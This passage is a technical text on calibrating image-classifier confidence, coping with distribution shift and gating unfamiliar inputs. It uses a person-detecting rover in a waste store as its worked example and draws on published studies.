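It can't repair the damage to the ranking. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained networks from scratch on ImageNet and on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel, varying only the amount of label smoothing, α. Smoothing sometimes reduced the error rate slightly when the networks answered every input. But as the confidence threshold rose, the smoothed networks fell behind the ordinary ones, and more smoothing made them worse. To keep the error rate to 1% on ImageNet,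 every smoothed network had to reject nearly all the images. In one street scene, both kinds of network mistook part of the pavement for road, but only the smoothed one was highly confident about it.

Their explanation is that smoothing pushes the highest logit down during training, and does so more strongly when the answer is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong. Right answers therefore lose more confidence than wrong ones, so the two become harder to tell apart.

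Logit normalization is a remedy that needs no retraining. It divides each input's logits by a measure of their overall size. Unlike a temperature, this divisor varies between inputs, so it can change how they rank by confidence. Logit normalization recovered most of what the smoothed networks had lost. Because it changes the scores, the designer has to recalibrate them and refit the thresholds afterwards.

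Label smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that some papers don't mention it. Xia and colleagues found that many publicly available networks that were accurate but poor at abstaining had been trained with it. Whoever supplies the rover's network should be able to say whether they used label smoothing. If they can't, the designer can compare risk-coverage curves with and without logit normalization on the rover's frames. A large improvement with normalization would be a good reason to use it.

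## When conditions differ from the test data

The rover's thresholds, its temperature and the bounds on its error rates all come from labelled frames, and they hold only if the frames in use come from the same source. In a working waste store they often won't, because lenses gather dust, someone replaces a camera with a newer model, or a maintenance crew arrives for a week. Engineers call such a difference between the test data and the data in use a distribution shift.

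The remedy depends on what has changed. Fog, dim light or a new camera changes the inputs, so a person looks different in the image but the correct label is still "person". The maintenance crew changes the class frequencies, because more frames contain people even though each frame may look much like a test frame. A forklift in a store that never had one is a new class, which requires a separate test of the image rather than a correction of the scores.

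### The same beliefs, less often true

Suppose condensation forms on the rover's lens. It blurs outlines, so some people get scores as low as an empty corridor's, and glare raises the scores of some empty corridors. The table compares illustrative counts for 10,000 clear-lens frames from the earlier test with those for 10,000 fogged-lens frames.

| | "person" | "unknown" | "no person" |
|---|---|---|---|
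| clear lens, person ahead | 900 | 97 | 3 |
| clear lens, nobody ahead | 45 | 855 | 8,100 |
| clear lens, total | 945 | 952 | 8,103 |
| fogged lens, person ahead | 850 | 90 | 60 |
| fogged lens, nobody ahead | 90 | 860 | 8,050 |
| fogged lens, total | 940 | 950 | 8,110 |

The agent receives each belief about as often as before, but 0.74% of its "no person" beliefs are now false, up from 0.04% with the clear lens. A threshold can't prevent this, because it only compares the score with a fixed number. The number of frames that score below 0.005 can stay the same while the share of them that contain a person grows, and that share can't be measured without labels.

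Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, gives a formula for this effect in a simple model. The model covers classifiers for the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, so it is only an analogy for camera images. A two-class classifier that was calibrated on the old data reports a confidence of σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) for a logit of size t, but its accuracy after the shift is σ(κt). The factor κ depends on how much the data have changed, and a κ below 1 means overconfidence. If κ were 0.5 for the rover, a frame with a person score of 0.005 would contain a person 6.6% of the time. A temperature of 1/κ, here 2, would correct the scores, but finding κ requires knowing the accuracy on the new data.

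### When people become more common

A change in class frequencies is easier to correct, because Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. A calibrated score combines the evidence in the image with how common people were in the calibration data. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds after seeing the image = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio compares how probable such an image is with a person ahead and with nobody ahead. Suppose 10% of the frames contained a person when the designer calibrated the classifier, and a new frame scores 0.004. During the maintenance week, half the frames contain a person. The correction then works as follows:

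1. The old odds before seeing the image were 0.1/0.9, or 0.111.
2. The odds after seeing it were 0.004/0.996, or 0.00402.
3. Dividing the second number by the first gives a likelihood ratio of 0.0361.
4. With people in half the frames, the odds before seeing the image are 1, so the new odds after seeing it are 0.0361.
5. These odds correspond to a probability of 0.035.

That is seven times the rover's limit of 0.005. Asserting "no person" now has an expected loss of 3.5, compared with 0.5 for slowing down, so the belief should change to "unknown". With several classes, the designer multiplies each class's score by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one, then divides each result by the sum of the results.

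The designer can instead leave the scores alone and move the thresholds, as this table shows.

| Frames with a person | Meaning of a score of 0.004 | Threshold for "no person" | Threshold for "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0004 | 0.052 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.035 | 0.00056 | 0.50 |

The old thresholds also cause errors when people appear less often than in the test data. If only 1% of frames contain a person, a score of 0.9 means a 0.45 probability that a person is present, so the old upper threshold would make the rover stop when there is usually no one there.

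The average error rate can hide the problem in a busy week. If half the frames contain a person and the classifier still misses 3 people in 1,000, then 0.33% of all "no person" beliefs are false. This is nine times the old rate but still under 0.5%, because most of these beliefs come from frames with scores far below the threshold. The rover should have slowed down for the frames with scores just below the threshold.

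A change in prevalence from 10% to 50% adds ln 9, about 2.2, to the logarithm of the odds. Platt scaling can make this correction through its constant b, but temperature scaling can't, because it only multiplies the logarithm of the odds. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) reports, from 30 medical classification tasks, that ignoring changes in prevalence can severely damage calibration, decision thresholds and estimates of performance.

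The correction assumes that only the frequencies have changed. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) writes this as an unchanged p(x | y), the probability of an image x given its class y. For the rover, people and corridors without people must both look the same to the camera as they did in the calibration data. A maintenance crew could easily break this assumption, because its members crouch beside drums and carry panels that hide half their bodies, while the calibration frames mostly showed people walking. The likelihood ratio of 0.0361 would then be too low, and so would the corrected probability of 0.035.

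### Estimating the new frequency

The designer also needs to know the new frequency. Counting "person" beliefs gives a biased answer. If 1% of frames contain a person and the error rates are those for the clear lens, the agent receives "person" in 0.9 × 1% + 0.5% × 99% = 1.4% of frames. The confusion matrix allows a correction:

estimated frequency = (rate of "person" beliefs − 0.005) / (0.900 − 0.005)

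Here 0.900 is the share of frames with a person that lead to the belief "person", and 0.005 is the share of frames without a person that do. Other methods use only the scores. They correct every score using the old frequency as a first guess, take the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing. The medical study found that estimates made without new labels were accurate, and it used them to adjust the classifiers.

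Thresholding can also discard information needed for the estimate. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) points out that counting beliefs treats a score just above the threshold like a score of almost 1. If the proportion of scores close to the threshold changes, the accuracy of the estimate changes too.

A change in the images is more dangerous. Suppose 10% of frames still contain a person, but heavy condensation on the lens cuts the share of those frames that lead to "person" from 90% to 45%. The rate of "person" beliefs falls to 4.95%, and the formula estimates that 5% of frames contain a person. Software that used this estimate would raise the threshold for "no person" from 0.005 to about 0.011, so the rover would drive on more readily when its camera was least reliable. A cautious designer would let the estimate lower this threshold but never raise it. The store's entry log may give a better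 estimate, since condensation doesn't affect it.

### Corrections fitted on familiar images

No formula like Bayes' rule corrects for changed images, so the designer has to rely on experiments. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison of calibration methods on such images. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of severity to the test images of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They fitted temperature scaling on undistorted images and compared it with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. The table gives the ECE across the distorted sets. The upper quartile is the value that a quarter of the sets exceeded.

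| Images | ECE | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped on these images, but its advantage shrank as the distortion grew. When Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the input categories in a collection of online advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. The ensemble did best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. Doubling the number of filters in a single network gave no such benefit, so the improvement seems to come from averaging networks that disagree rather than from size.

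Calibration doesn't worsen with distortion in every network: the newer, underconfident ones that Hekler and colleagues tested on ImageNet were an exception.

### Adding unrelated images

Results on artificially distorted images don't always carry over to real changes, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues at Imperial College London used mostly natural changes in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). They trained 420 models on eight tasks and compared ten methods of correcting scores after training. They tested mammogram classifiers on images from other scanners, chest X-ray classifiers on another hospital's patients, tissue classifiers on differently stained samples, and wildlife classifiers on photographs from new locations.

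What mattered most was whether the fitting data included some images that had nothing to do with the task. To do this with temperature scaling, the designer takes these steps:

1. Collect the usual labelled images for fitting the temperature.
2. Add about a tenth as many unrelated images. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures for all eight tasks.
3. Label each unrelated image with an equal share for every class, so that with three classes each gets one third.
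4. Fit a single temperature on the combined set.

A two-class example shows why this changes the temperature. Suppose the classifier assigns 0.995 confidence to each of 1,000 ordinary images, all correctly classified, and to each of 100 textures. At T = 1, each ordinary image adds 0.005 to the negative log-likelihood and each texture adds 2.65, for a total of about 270. At T = 2, they add 0.068 and 1.39, or about 208 in total. The textures therefore raise the temperature, even though the classifier made no mistakes on the ordinary images.

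For single networks, the methods that included unrelated images gave the best calibration on changed data in all eight tasks, even for medical images, which look nothing like photographs of textures. Plain temperature scaling with texture photographs added did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for changed conditions. After accounting for the extra images, Roschewitz and colleagues found no significant differences among the correction methods.

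The example also shows a trade-off, because at T = 2 the classifier reports a confidence of only 0.934 on ordinary images that it always gets right. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this trade-off in five of the eight tasks, and calibration on familiar data sometimes became substantially worse. For the rover, the error is at least on the safe side, since it makes the rover slow down in more empty corridors.

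For ensembles, it is better not to add textures. Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the outputs of three models at a time and found that adding textures often worsened calibration on changed images, and worsened it even more on familiar ones. This is probably because averaging already lowers confidence where the models disagree, and raising their temperatures as well lowers it too much. Fitting an ordinary temperature for each model and then averaging the corrected scores worked better. Fitting one temperature after averaging gave better calibration on familiar data but worse calibration on changed data.

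Ensembles of models that the team had adapted from large pretrained networks gave the best results overall. A rover's computer may be unable to run three such networks at ten frames a second. If so, the next choice is a single adapted network with textures. Training with label smoothing and a penalty on confident outputs also gave good raw scores under changed conditions. But it seems a poor choice for the rover because label smoothing makes abstention less effective, and Roschewitz and colleagues found that special training is unnecessary if the designer corrects the scores afterwards.

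Their measures, ECE and the Brier score, are averages, so the designer still has to test scores near the threshold in each new building.

### When the classifier stays confident

Some changes remove so much information that the classifier is usually wrong, and its confidence may still not fall enough to reflect this. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Beyond Accuracy*, using satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each of 16 image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) without changing the encoders. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels.

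Average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at the third level of cloud and 0.15 at the fifth, where cloud covered the whole image. Low accuracy is expected under complete cloud, but a useful classifier would have reported low confidence too. Nearly all of these classifiers were overconfident, and they became more so as the cloud thickened.

Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, left this error almost unchanged. At the third level of cloud, the average ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Lehmann and colleagues did not try adding unrelated images, so their result doesn't contradict the Imperial College study. But it does show that a temperature fitted only on clean images can do little to reduce the error when the change is severe.

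Two other remedies had mixed results. Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat at the third level, but for one encoder it made calibration worse at the fifth. The five classifiers in each average shared an encoder, so they probably disagreed less than the separately trained networks of Ovadia and colleagues. A Gaussian-process classifier, which averages over many functions that fit the training data, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but raised it from about 0.036 to 0.108 on clean images.

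Abstention failed for the same reason as temperature scaling. A confidence threshold can't separate errors from correct answers that have the same confidence. Lehmann and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved when each classifier withheld its least confident 10% of answers. The improvement shrank to nothing as the corruption grew, and for a few encoders accuracy fell slightly.

The encoders pretrained on satellite images may have failed more badly because their outputs changed less when the image did. The similarity between their outputs for clean and corrupted images averaged about 0.82, where 1 means no change, compared with 0.61 for the other encoders. If the numbers reaching the classifier hardly change, its confidence is unlikely to fall much. Lehmann and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and one of their own encoders doesn't fit it, since its outputs changed little but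 it was the least overconfident. The study also used artificial corruptions and unmodified encoders, which limits how far its results apply to a network that a rover team has retrained on its own frames.

Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by calibration on clean images and again at the third level of cloud. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best encoder under cloud was only average under motion blur. A rover team that picks the best-calibrated network on clear frames therefore learns very little about which one to trust in steam.

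### Testing each condition separately

The designer should list the conditions the rover can realistically meet, such as a clear lens, condensation, dim light, a replacement camera and a busy week, and collect labelled frames in each. Each condition needs its own confusion matrix and its own bound on wrong "no person" beliefs.

Pooling the conditions would hide the bad ones. If the lens is fogged in one frame out of 20, the error rates of 0.04% and 0.74% combine to about 0.07%. Testing six conditions separately takes 3,588 error-free "no person" beliefs, 598 for each condition. If all six bounds must hold together with 95% confidence, each condition needs 956, or 5,736 in total. The examples must again be independent.

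Artificial fog is an easy way to find out which conditions deserve this effort, but the bounds should come from frames taken in real steam with the rover's own camera. Even a thorough set of tests covers only the conditions on the list, so it won't show what happens with a kind of lamp that nobody thought of, or when condensation and a new camera occur together.

### Thresholds for the worst credible condition

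The simplest safe choice is a single pair of thresholds that meets the error limit in every listed condition. For example, if people could appear in half the frames during a busy week, the raw threshold for "no person" should be at most 0.00056.

Using a single strict threshold makes the rover slower in good conditions. Suppose the fogged lens requires a threshold of 0.0008, and 1,200 of the 8,103 clear frames that led to "no person" have scores between 0.0008 and 0.005. The rover would now slow down in all 1,200, which adds 600 to the cost of 10,000 clear frames, or 0.06 per frame. If, in fogged frames, the stricter threshold turns 50 of the 60 missed people into "unknown" but also adds 1,200 needless slowdowns, it lowers the cost by about 0.44 per frame. With these illustrative numbers, a single strict threshold lowers the average cost only if the lens is fogged more than about 12% of the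 time.

An error limit that must hold in every condition requires the strict threshold, but the rover can use a looser one in clear air if something other than the classifier identifies the condition. For example, it could use a humidity sensor to decide when to apply the thresholds for condensation, and a camera's serial number to look up the thresholds for that camera. If the sensor fails or its reading is doubtful, the rover should use the strict thresholds.

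In some conditions, no threshold will meet the limit. In complete cloud, the satellite classifiers had high confidence but were almost always wrong, and a stricter threshold would mostly have discarded correct and incorrect answers alike. In these conditions, the abstraction layer should assert "unknown" for every frame. The agent's plan for prolonged doubt, which ends in a call to an operator, then handles the delay.

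A threshold chosen for the worst listed condition does not protect against a worse one. It also does not help when a person scores lower than almost every empty corridor, as the crouching technician might through a fogged lens.

### Watching the beliefs in use

Once the rover is working, the abstraction layer can log, with almost no overhead, how often it asserts each belief. The illustrative examples show that watching the rate of "unknown" alone isn't enough to detect a change in conditions, although doubtful scores ought to become more common when one occurs.

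| Condition | "person" | "unknown" | "no person" | False "no person" beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original test | 9.5% | 9.5% | 81.0% | 0.04% |
| person in half the frames | 45.3% | 9.6% | 45.2% | 0.33% |
| fogged lens | 9.4% | 9.5% | 81.1% | 0.74% |

The busy week hardly changes the rate of "unknown" but greatly changes the other two rates, so the log should include all three. The fogged lens doesn't show up in any of them, because it lowers the scores for some people and raises the scores for a similar number of empty corridors.

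A sudden change in any of the rates is still a good reason to slow the rover down and investigate, though the cause may be harmless, such as a changed patrol route. The designer can reduce false alarms by comparing each corridor's rates with its past rates at the same time of day. Steady rates, however, are not evidence that the beliefs are still true.

Bahi's more elaborate method estimates accuracy from unlabelled data by slightly perturbing the inputs and observing how the predictions respond, then sets a new temperature from that estimate. It halved the calibration gap on artificial data but was unreliable on five real graphs. A single temperature chosen with the true labels worked on all five, so the unreliable step was estimating the accuracy. Although the tests used graphs rather than camera images, the result is a good argument against letting the rover refit its own thresholds without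 labels.

### Labelling frames from use

The remaining check is to have people label a sample of frames from the working rover. The sample must include frames that led to "no person", because labelling only the frames that caused an operator call would leave out the missed people.

Suppose the false rate among these beliefs has risen to 0.74%, as with the fogged lens. A random sample needs 404 independent "no person" frames for a 95% chance of including at least one error. At 50 labels a day, that takes more than eight days, while the rover keeps driving. Sudden faults need to be detected faster, for example with a daily test in which the rover photographs a dummy at a known spot and the abstraction layer must assert "person". This test catches a badly fogged lens within a day, but it checks only one pose in one place.

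The designer can use the scores to choose which frames to label, sampling more heavily from those just below the threshold, where missed people are probably more common. The results are then weighted by how many frames fall in each range of scores. Without the weights, the sample would exaggerate the overall error rate. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* notes that using a classifier in this way can give a narrower confidence interval for the same number of labels. The sample must still include some frames with very low scores, or confident mistakes would go unnoticed.

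Someone labelling a fogged frame may be unable to see the person either, and will then record the rover's false belief as correct. A larger sample does not remove this error. For at least part of the sample, the labeller therefore needs a source that the fog does not affect, such as a fixed camera in the corridor or the laser scanner.

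## Withholding beliefs about unfamiliar inputs

When a forklift enters the waste store for the first time, the rover's classifier has no class for it. People who label the logged frames will notice eventually, but the abstraction layer must determine immediately what to assert about the current frame. It can use an out-of-distribution (OOD) gate, a test that withholds beliefs about inputs judged unlike the training data. Here, "unfamiliar" means OOD, and "familiar" means similar to the training data.

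### Why a forklift can get a confident score

Because softmax has no term for "none of these", its scores are at best probabilities given that the image shows one of the known classes. Suppose someone who knew about forklifts would give this frame a probability of 0.98 for "something else", 0.0192 for equipment, 0.00072 for empty floor and 0.00008 for a person. A perfect three-class classifier's scores must sum to 1, so it divides the last three numbers by their sum, 0.02, and outputs 0.96, 0.036 and 0.004. Since 0.004 is below the rover's lower threshold of 0.005, the abstraction layer asserts "no person", although the classifier has never learned where a forklift's driver sits.

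*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) shows that a confidence threshold can fail badly when one class is missing from the training data. In that case, the best rule rejects an input when the classifier's confidence is too high compared with what it would be if the missing class received its share of the probability. A confidence threshold does the opposite and rejects inputs with low confidence.

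Low confidence reveals some odd images, provided the classifier has the right rival class. In *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, Salay and Czarnecki (2022) propose that slower symbolic reasoning take over when a classifier is unsure. A person walking beside a bicycle might score 0.55 for cyclist and 0.40 for pedestrian, which is uncertain enough to trigger the symbolic reasoning. But they concede that another image, which only looks like a cyclist, would trigger it only if the classifier had a class called "BicycleRide".

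There is also a proof that many networks become more confident far from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. The proof then runs as follows:

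1. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α.
2. Beyond some value of α, the input stays in one region for good.
3. In that region, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to α, unless two classes have identical linear parts, which hardly ever happens in a trained network.
4. The softmax score of the leading class therefore approaches 1.

For example, with two classes and a gap of 0.5α, the confidence is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. A temperature of 2 only doubles the distance at which the classifier reaches a given confidence.

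Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to camera images, because pixel values have a maximum and so no frame can be arbitrarily far away. It does show that nothing in the design of these networks lowers their confidence on strange inputs. The researchers lowered it by also training the networks on noise images, with equal scores for all classes as the target.

### What the gates measure

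Designers usually add a gate to a trained network, because this leaves the network's accuracy unchanged and, as *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) notes, needs no retraining. Each gate computes a score s(x) for an input x and rejects x if the score is below a threshold.

The simplest gate uses the **maximum softmax score**:

s(x) = max_i p_i

This is just the classifier's confidence, and it works poorly for the rover. A frame with scores of 0.500 for equipment, 0.497 for empty floor and 0.003 for a person would fail almost any such gate, even though the uncertainty has nothing to do with people. The forklift would pass with its score of 0.96.

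The **energy score** uses the overall size of the logits:

s(x) = ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

(Papers usually define energy as minus this quantity, so unfamiliar inputs should have high energy.) The logits 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 from the rover's first image give a score of 2.24. Subtracting 10 from each logit leaves the softmax scores unchanged but lowers the energy score to −7.76, so this gate can use information that softmax discards. However, the usual training objective, like softmax, depends only on differences between logits. Training therefore doesn't directly favor larger logits for familiar images, and the gate works only to the extent that familiar images get larger logits anyway.

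A third kind of gate measures **distance in feature space**. The features e(x) are the numbers that the network calculates just before the logits. For each class c, the designer stores the average features μ_c of its training images, along with one table Σ of how the features vary and correlate. The Mahalanobis score is

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

which is minus the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured relative to the usual variation. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.04. An image that differs from the average by 2 in the first feature has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. One that differs by only 0.6 in the second has a squared distance of 0.6²/0.04 = 9, so it counts as much less familiar.

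The designer can also retrain the network with an **added class** for "none of these". Softmax can then assign the forklift's probability to that class, and the score is 1 − p_none. It is difficult to choose training examples for the added class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The added class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a specially constructed extra class prevents the arbitrarily high confidence that Hein's theorem describes far from the training data, but a forklift in a corridor isn't far away in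 that sense.

A related method, outlier exposure, keeps the original classes and trains the network to give equal scores to unrelated images. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection on most of their test collections but cut accuracy by more than 10% when familiar objects appeared in altered images. Using unrelated images to fit only a temperature, as in the Imperial College study, can't cause this loss of accuracy.

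### Combining the gate with the thresholds

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) scores unfamiliarity and likely error separately and sets a limit for each. The abstraction layer accepts a prediction only if it passes both tests. For the rover, a prediction passes the test for likely error if the person score is outside the range 0.005 to 0.9.

| Gate | Person score | Belief |
|---|---|---|
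| accepts | below 0.005 or above 0.9 | "no person" or "person" |
| accepts | in between | "unknown" |
| rejects | below 0.005 or above 0.9 | "unknown" |
| rejects | in between | "unknown" |

The gate changes the belief only in the third row, where the classifier is confident about an input it has no good basis for judging. The gate can only replace a definite belief with "unknown", so the agent receives no new kind of belief, and a proof that covers every combination of beliefs still holds.

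If someone in an unfamiliar protective suit gets a person score of 0.97 but the gate rejects the frame, the rover slows down instead of stopping. A designer who thinks a slow rover is still dangerous could let high person scores bypass the gate and apply it only to "no person". The rover would then make more needless stops for mannequins and posters, but it would not miss any more people.

The reason for an "unknown" can matter too. A second look may resolve an uncertain frame, but moving a metre closer won't make an unfamiliar object, such as a forklift, any more familiar. The abstraction layer could pass on the reason as a separate belief so that the agent calls the operator sooner for unfamiliar objects, but verification would then have to cover more combinations of beliefs.

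### Recalibrating after the gate

The gate changes which frames reach the thresholds, so a temperature fitted on all frames may be wrong for the accepted ones. Suppose 1,000 frames have person scores close to 0.004, and 4 of them contain a person, so the scores are calibrated. The gate rejects 300 frames because of steam, and all 300 are empty. Of the 700 left, 4 contain a person, or 0.57%, which is above the rover's limit of 0.5%. The classifier's scores are unchanged, but "no person" is no longer the belief with the lowest expected loss.

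The error can also go the other way. Suppose 20 of 1,000 frames with scores close to 0.02 contain a person, and the gate rejects 100 of these frames, including 16 that show a crouching technician. Only 4 of the remaining 900 frames, or 0.44%, contain a person. At that rate, the rover could keep driving in frames where its old threshold makes it slow down.

The designer should therefore set the gate's limit first, then use only accepted frames to recalibrate the scores, refit any data-based thresholds and calculate the error bounds. If the gate changes later, the designer must repeat these steps.

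### False alarms

Designers usually set the gate's limit at the value of s(x) that 5% of held-out familiar frames fall below. At ten familiar frames a second, such a gate produces an unwarranted "unknown" every two seconds on average, or 1,800 an hour. If it rejected 5% of the 8,103 frames that led to "no person" in the clear-lens test, the rover would slow down in about 405 more frames. At 0.5 each, these would add about 203 to a total cost of 1,001.

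The average of two seconds does not depend on how the rejections are spaced. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a real gate is more likely to reject nothing for a minute and then reject twenty frames in a row beside an unusual pipe. Combining frames over time can remove isolated false alarms but not a run like this.

If unfamiliar objects are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one frame in 1,000 shows an unfamiliar object, and the gate rejects 80% of those frames and 5% of familiar ones. In 100,000 frames, it rejects 80 unfamiliar frames and 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are right. An operator called for every alarm would soon stop looking. At about 10 frames a second, the gate would have to accept 99.83% of familiar frames to limit false alarms to one a minute, and it would then accept more unfamiliar frames too.

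### Reading the benchmarks

Published results mostly use two measures. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image has a higher s(x) than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. It is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation. The second measure counts false positives, which here are unfamiliar images, such as a forklift, that the gate accepts. The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, written FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the gate accepts 95% of familiar ones.

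AUROC averages over every possible limit, including many that no designer would use. FPR95 describes a single limit, which may be too strict or too loose for the rover. Neither depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so neither gives the share of alarms that are correct. They also don't measure whether the classifier's answer would have led to a wrong belief.

The results depend greatly on which unfamiliar images are used. OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, divides them into "far" collections, which are obviously unlike the known classes, and "near" ones, which resemble them. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists Textures as a far collection for ImageNet and NINCO as a near one. The first three rows below come from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), whose gate uses a network trained on images and text. The last two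 come from *BootOOD* (2025) and show DICE, an older gate that ignores the less important weights in a network's last layer.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 84.2% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | handwritten digits (far) | 99.97% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10, DICE | near | 77.6% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10, DICE | far | 85.2% | 54.1% |

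This recent gate has an AUROC of 84%, but at the usual limit it lets through three out of five near images. The rover's forklift is a near case because it is a large metal machine in a familiar corridor. Near images aren't harder for every gate. RankFeat, another method in the *BootOOD* comparison, had an AUROC of 77.3% on near images and 72.2% on far ones.

Even these figures may overstate how well the gates work. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), which calls near inputs the most safety-relevant kind, describes a leak that occurs when the supposedly unfamiliar classes were in the training data. According to *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026), most studies of object detectors pool all detections into one figure and take the familiar and unfamiliar images from different collections. A gate could then do well partly by recognizing a collection's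 style, which wouldn't help when the same camera photographs a forklift in the same corridor. The rover's designer should bring in a dozen kinds of unfamiliar object, photograph them with the rover's own camera, and report the results for each kind separately.

### Do these gates answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores won't solve the problem. A feature-distance gate tests whether an input's features are far from those of the training images. A gate based on softmax or energy tests, in effect, whether the network is unsure which known label to assign. Neither directly tests whether the input comes from a different source, and training only on known classes does not push a classifier to learn the difference.

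The clearest example is a network trained on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its training didn't require the features that separate dogs from cats, so dogs overlapped with cats in feature space. The Mahalanobis gate had an AUROC of 53.7% on dogs, barely better than guessing. If two images have the same features, any gate that relies only on those features must treat them alike.

A network's confidence can also be low on familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 60% for distinguishing these photographs from images of unseen classes. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, gates based on softmax or logits had an average FPR95 of more than 60%.

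They also tested the usual remedies. Combining a feature score with a softmax score helped with some networks and image collections but not others. Performance improved slowly with network size, and even a large network pretrained on internet images left more than 5% error that they consider irreducible. They estimated this limit by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to tell them apart. "Irreducible" is too strong, since a more flexible classifier might have separated them better, but a gate in real use would not have examples of unfamiliar images in advance.

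Modelling the familiar data directly has a different flaw. Suppose a single measurement follows a bell curve centred on 0 for familiar inputs and on 2 for unfamiliar ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A gate based on rarity rejects a reading of −3 because it is rare among familiar inputs, even though it is about 3,000 times rarer among unfamiliar ones. The decision should depend on the ratio of the two probabilities, and even a perfect model of the familiar data gives only one of them.

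One can also object that, for a rover, Li and colleagues test the wrong thing. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a runtime monitor should be judged by the wrong predictions it discards. A classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one, as the crouching technician shows, so good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that even the training set usually contains images that the classifier gets wrong. If the gate is judged by the wrong predictions it discards, rejecting an ambiguous photograph may be right, although Li and colleagues count it against the gate.

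This answers part of their case, but it doesn't help with the dogs, because the classifier's features give no sign that it is wrong about them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the internal features that an answer should rest on are present, and discarding the answer if they are not. Such a check could catch a confident answer based on the wrong features, but it would still accept one based on a feature that cats and dogs share.

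Li and colleagues give more moderate advice than their title suggests. They recommend deciding whether the network should detect a change or handle it, since a network that works well with a new camera is more useful than one that flags it. They accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps, and that a "none of these" class can work when its examples represent the inputs the system will receive. Such a class suits a closed waste store, where an inventory lists most of what can enter, better than a public road.

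### What familiar data alone can't teach

Some of these limits are mathematical. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that in several general settings, no method can reliably learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, extend this result to gates that must also reject likely errors. They show that if a method has even two different gates to choose from, no number of familiar examples can ensure that it gets as close as desired to the best possible rule, with high probability, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

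Suppose one gate lets forklifts through and rejects mannequins, while another does the opposite. The familiar frames are the same whether forklifts or mannequins arrive next month, so a method that uses only those frames will choose the same gate in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

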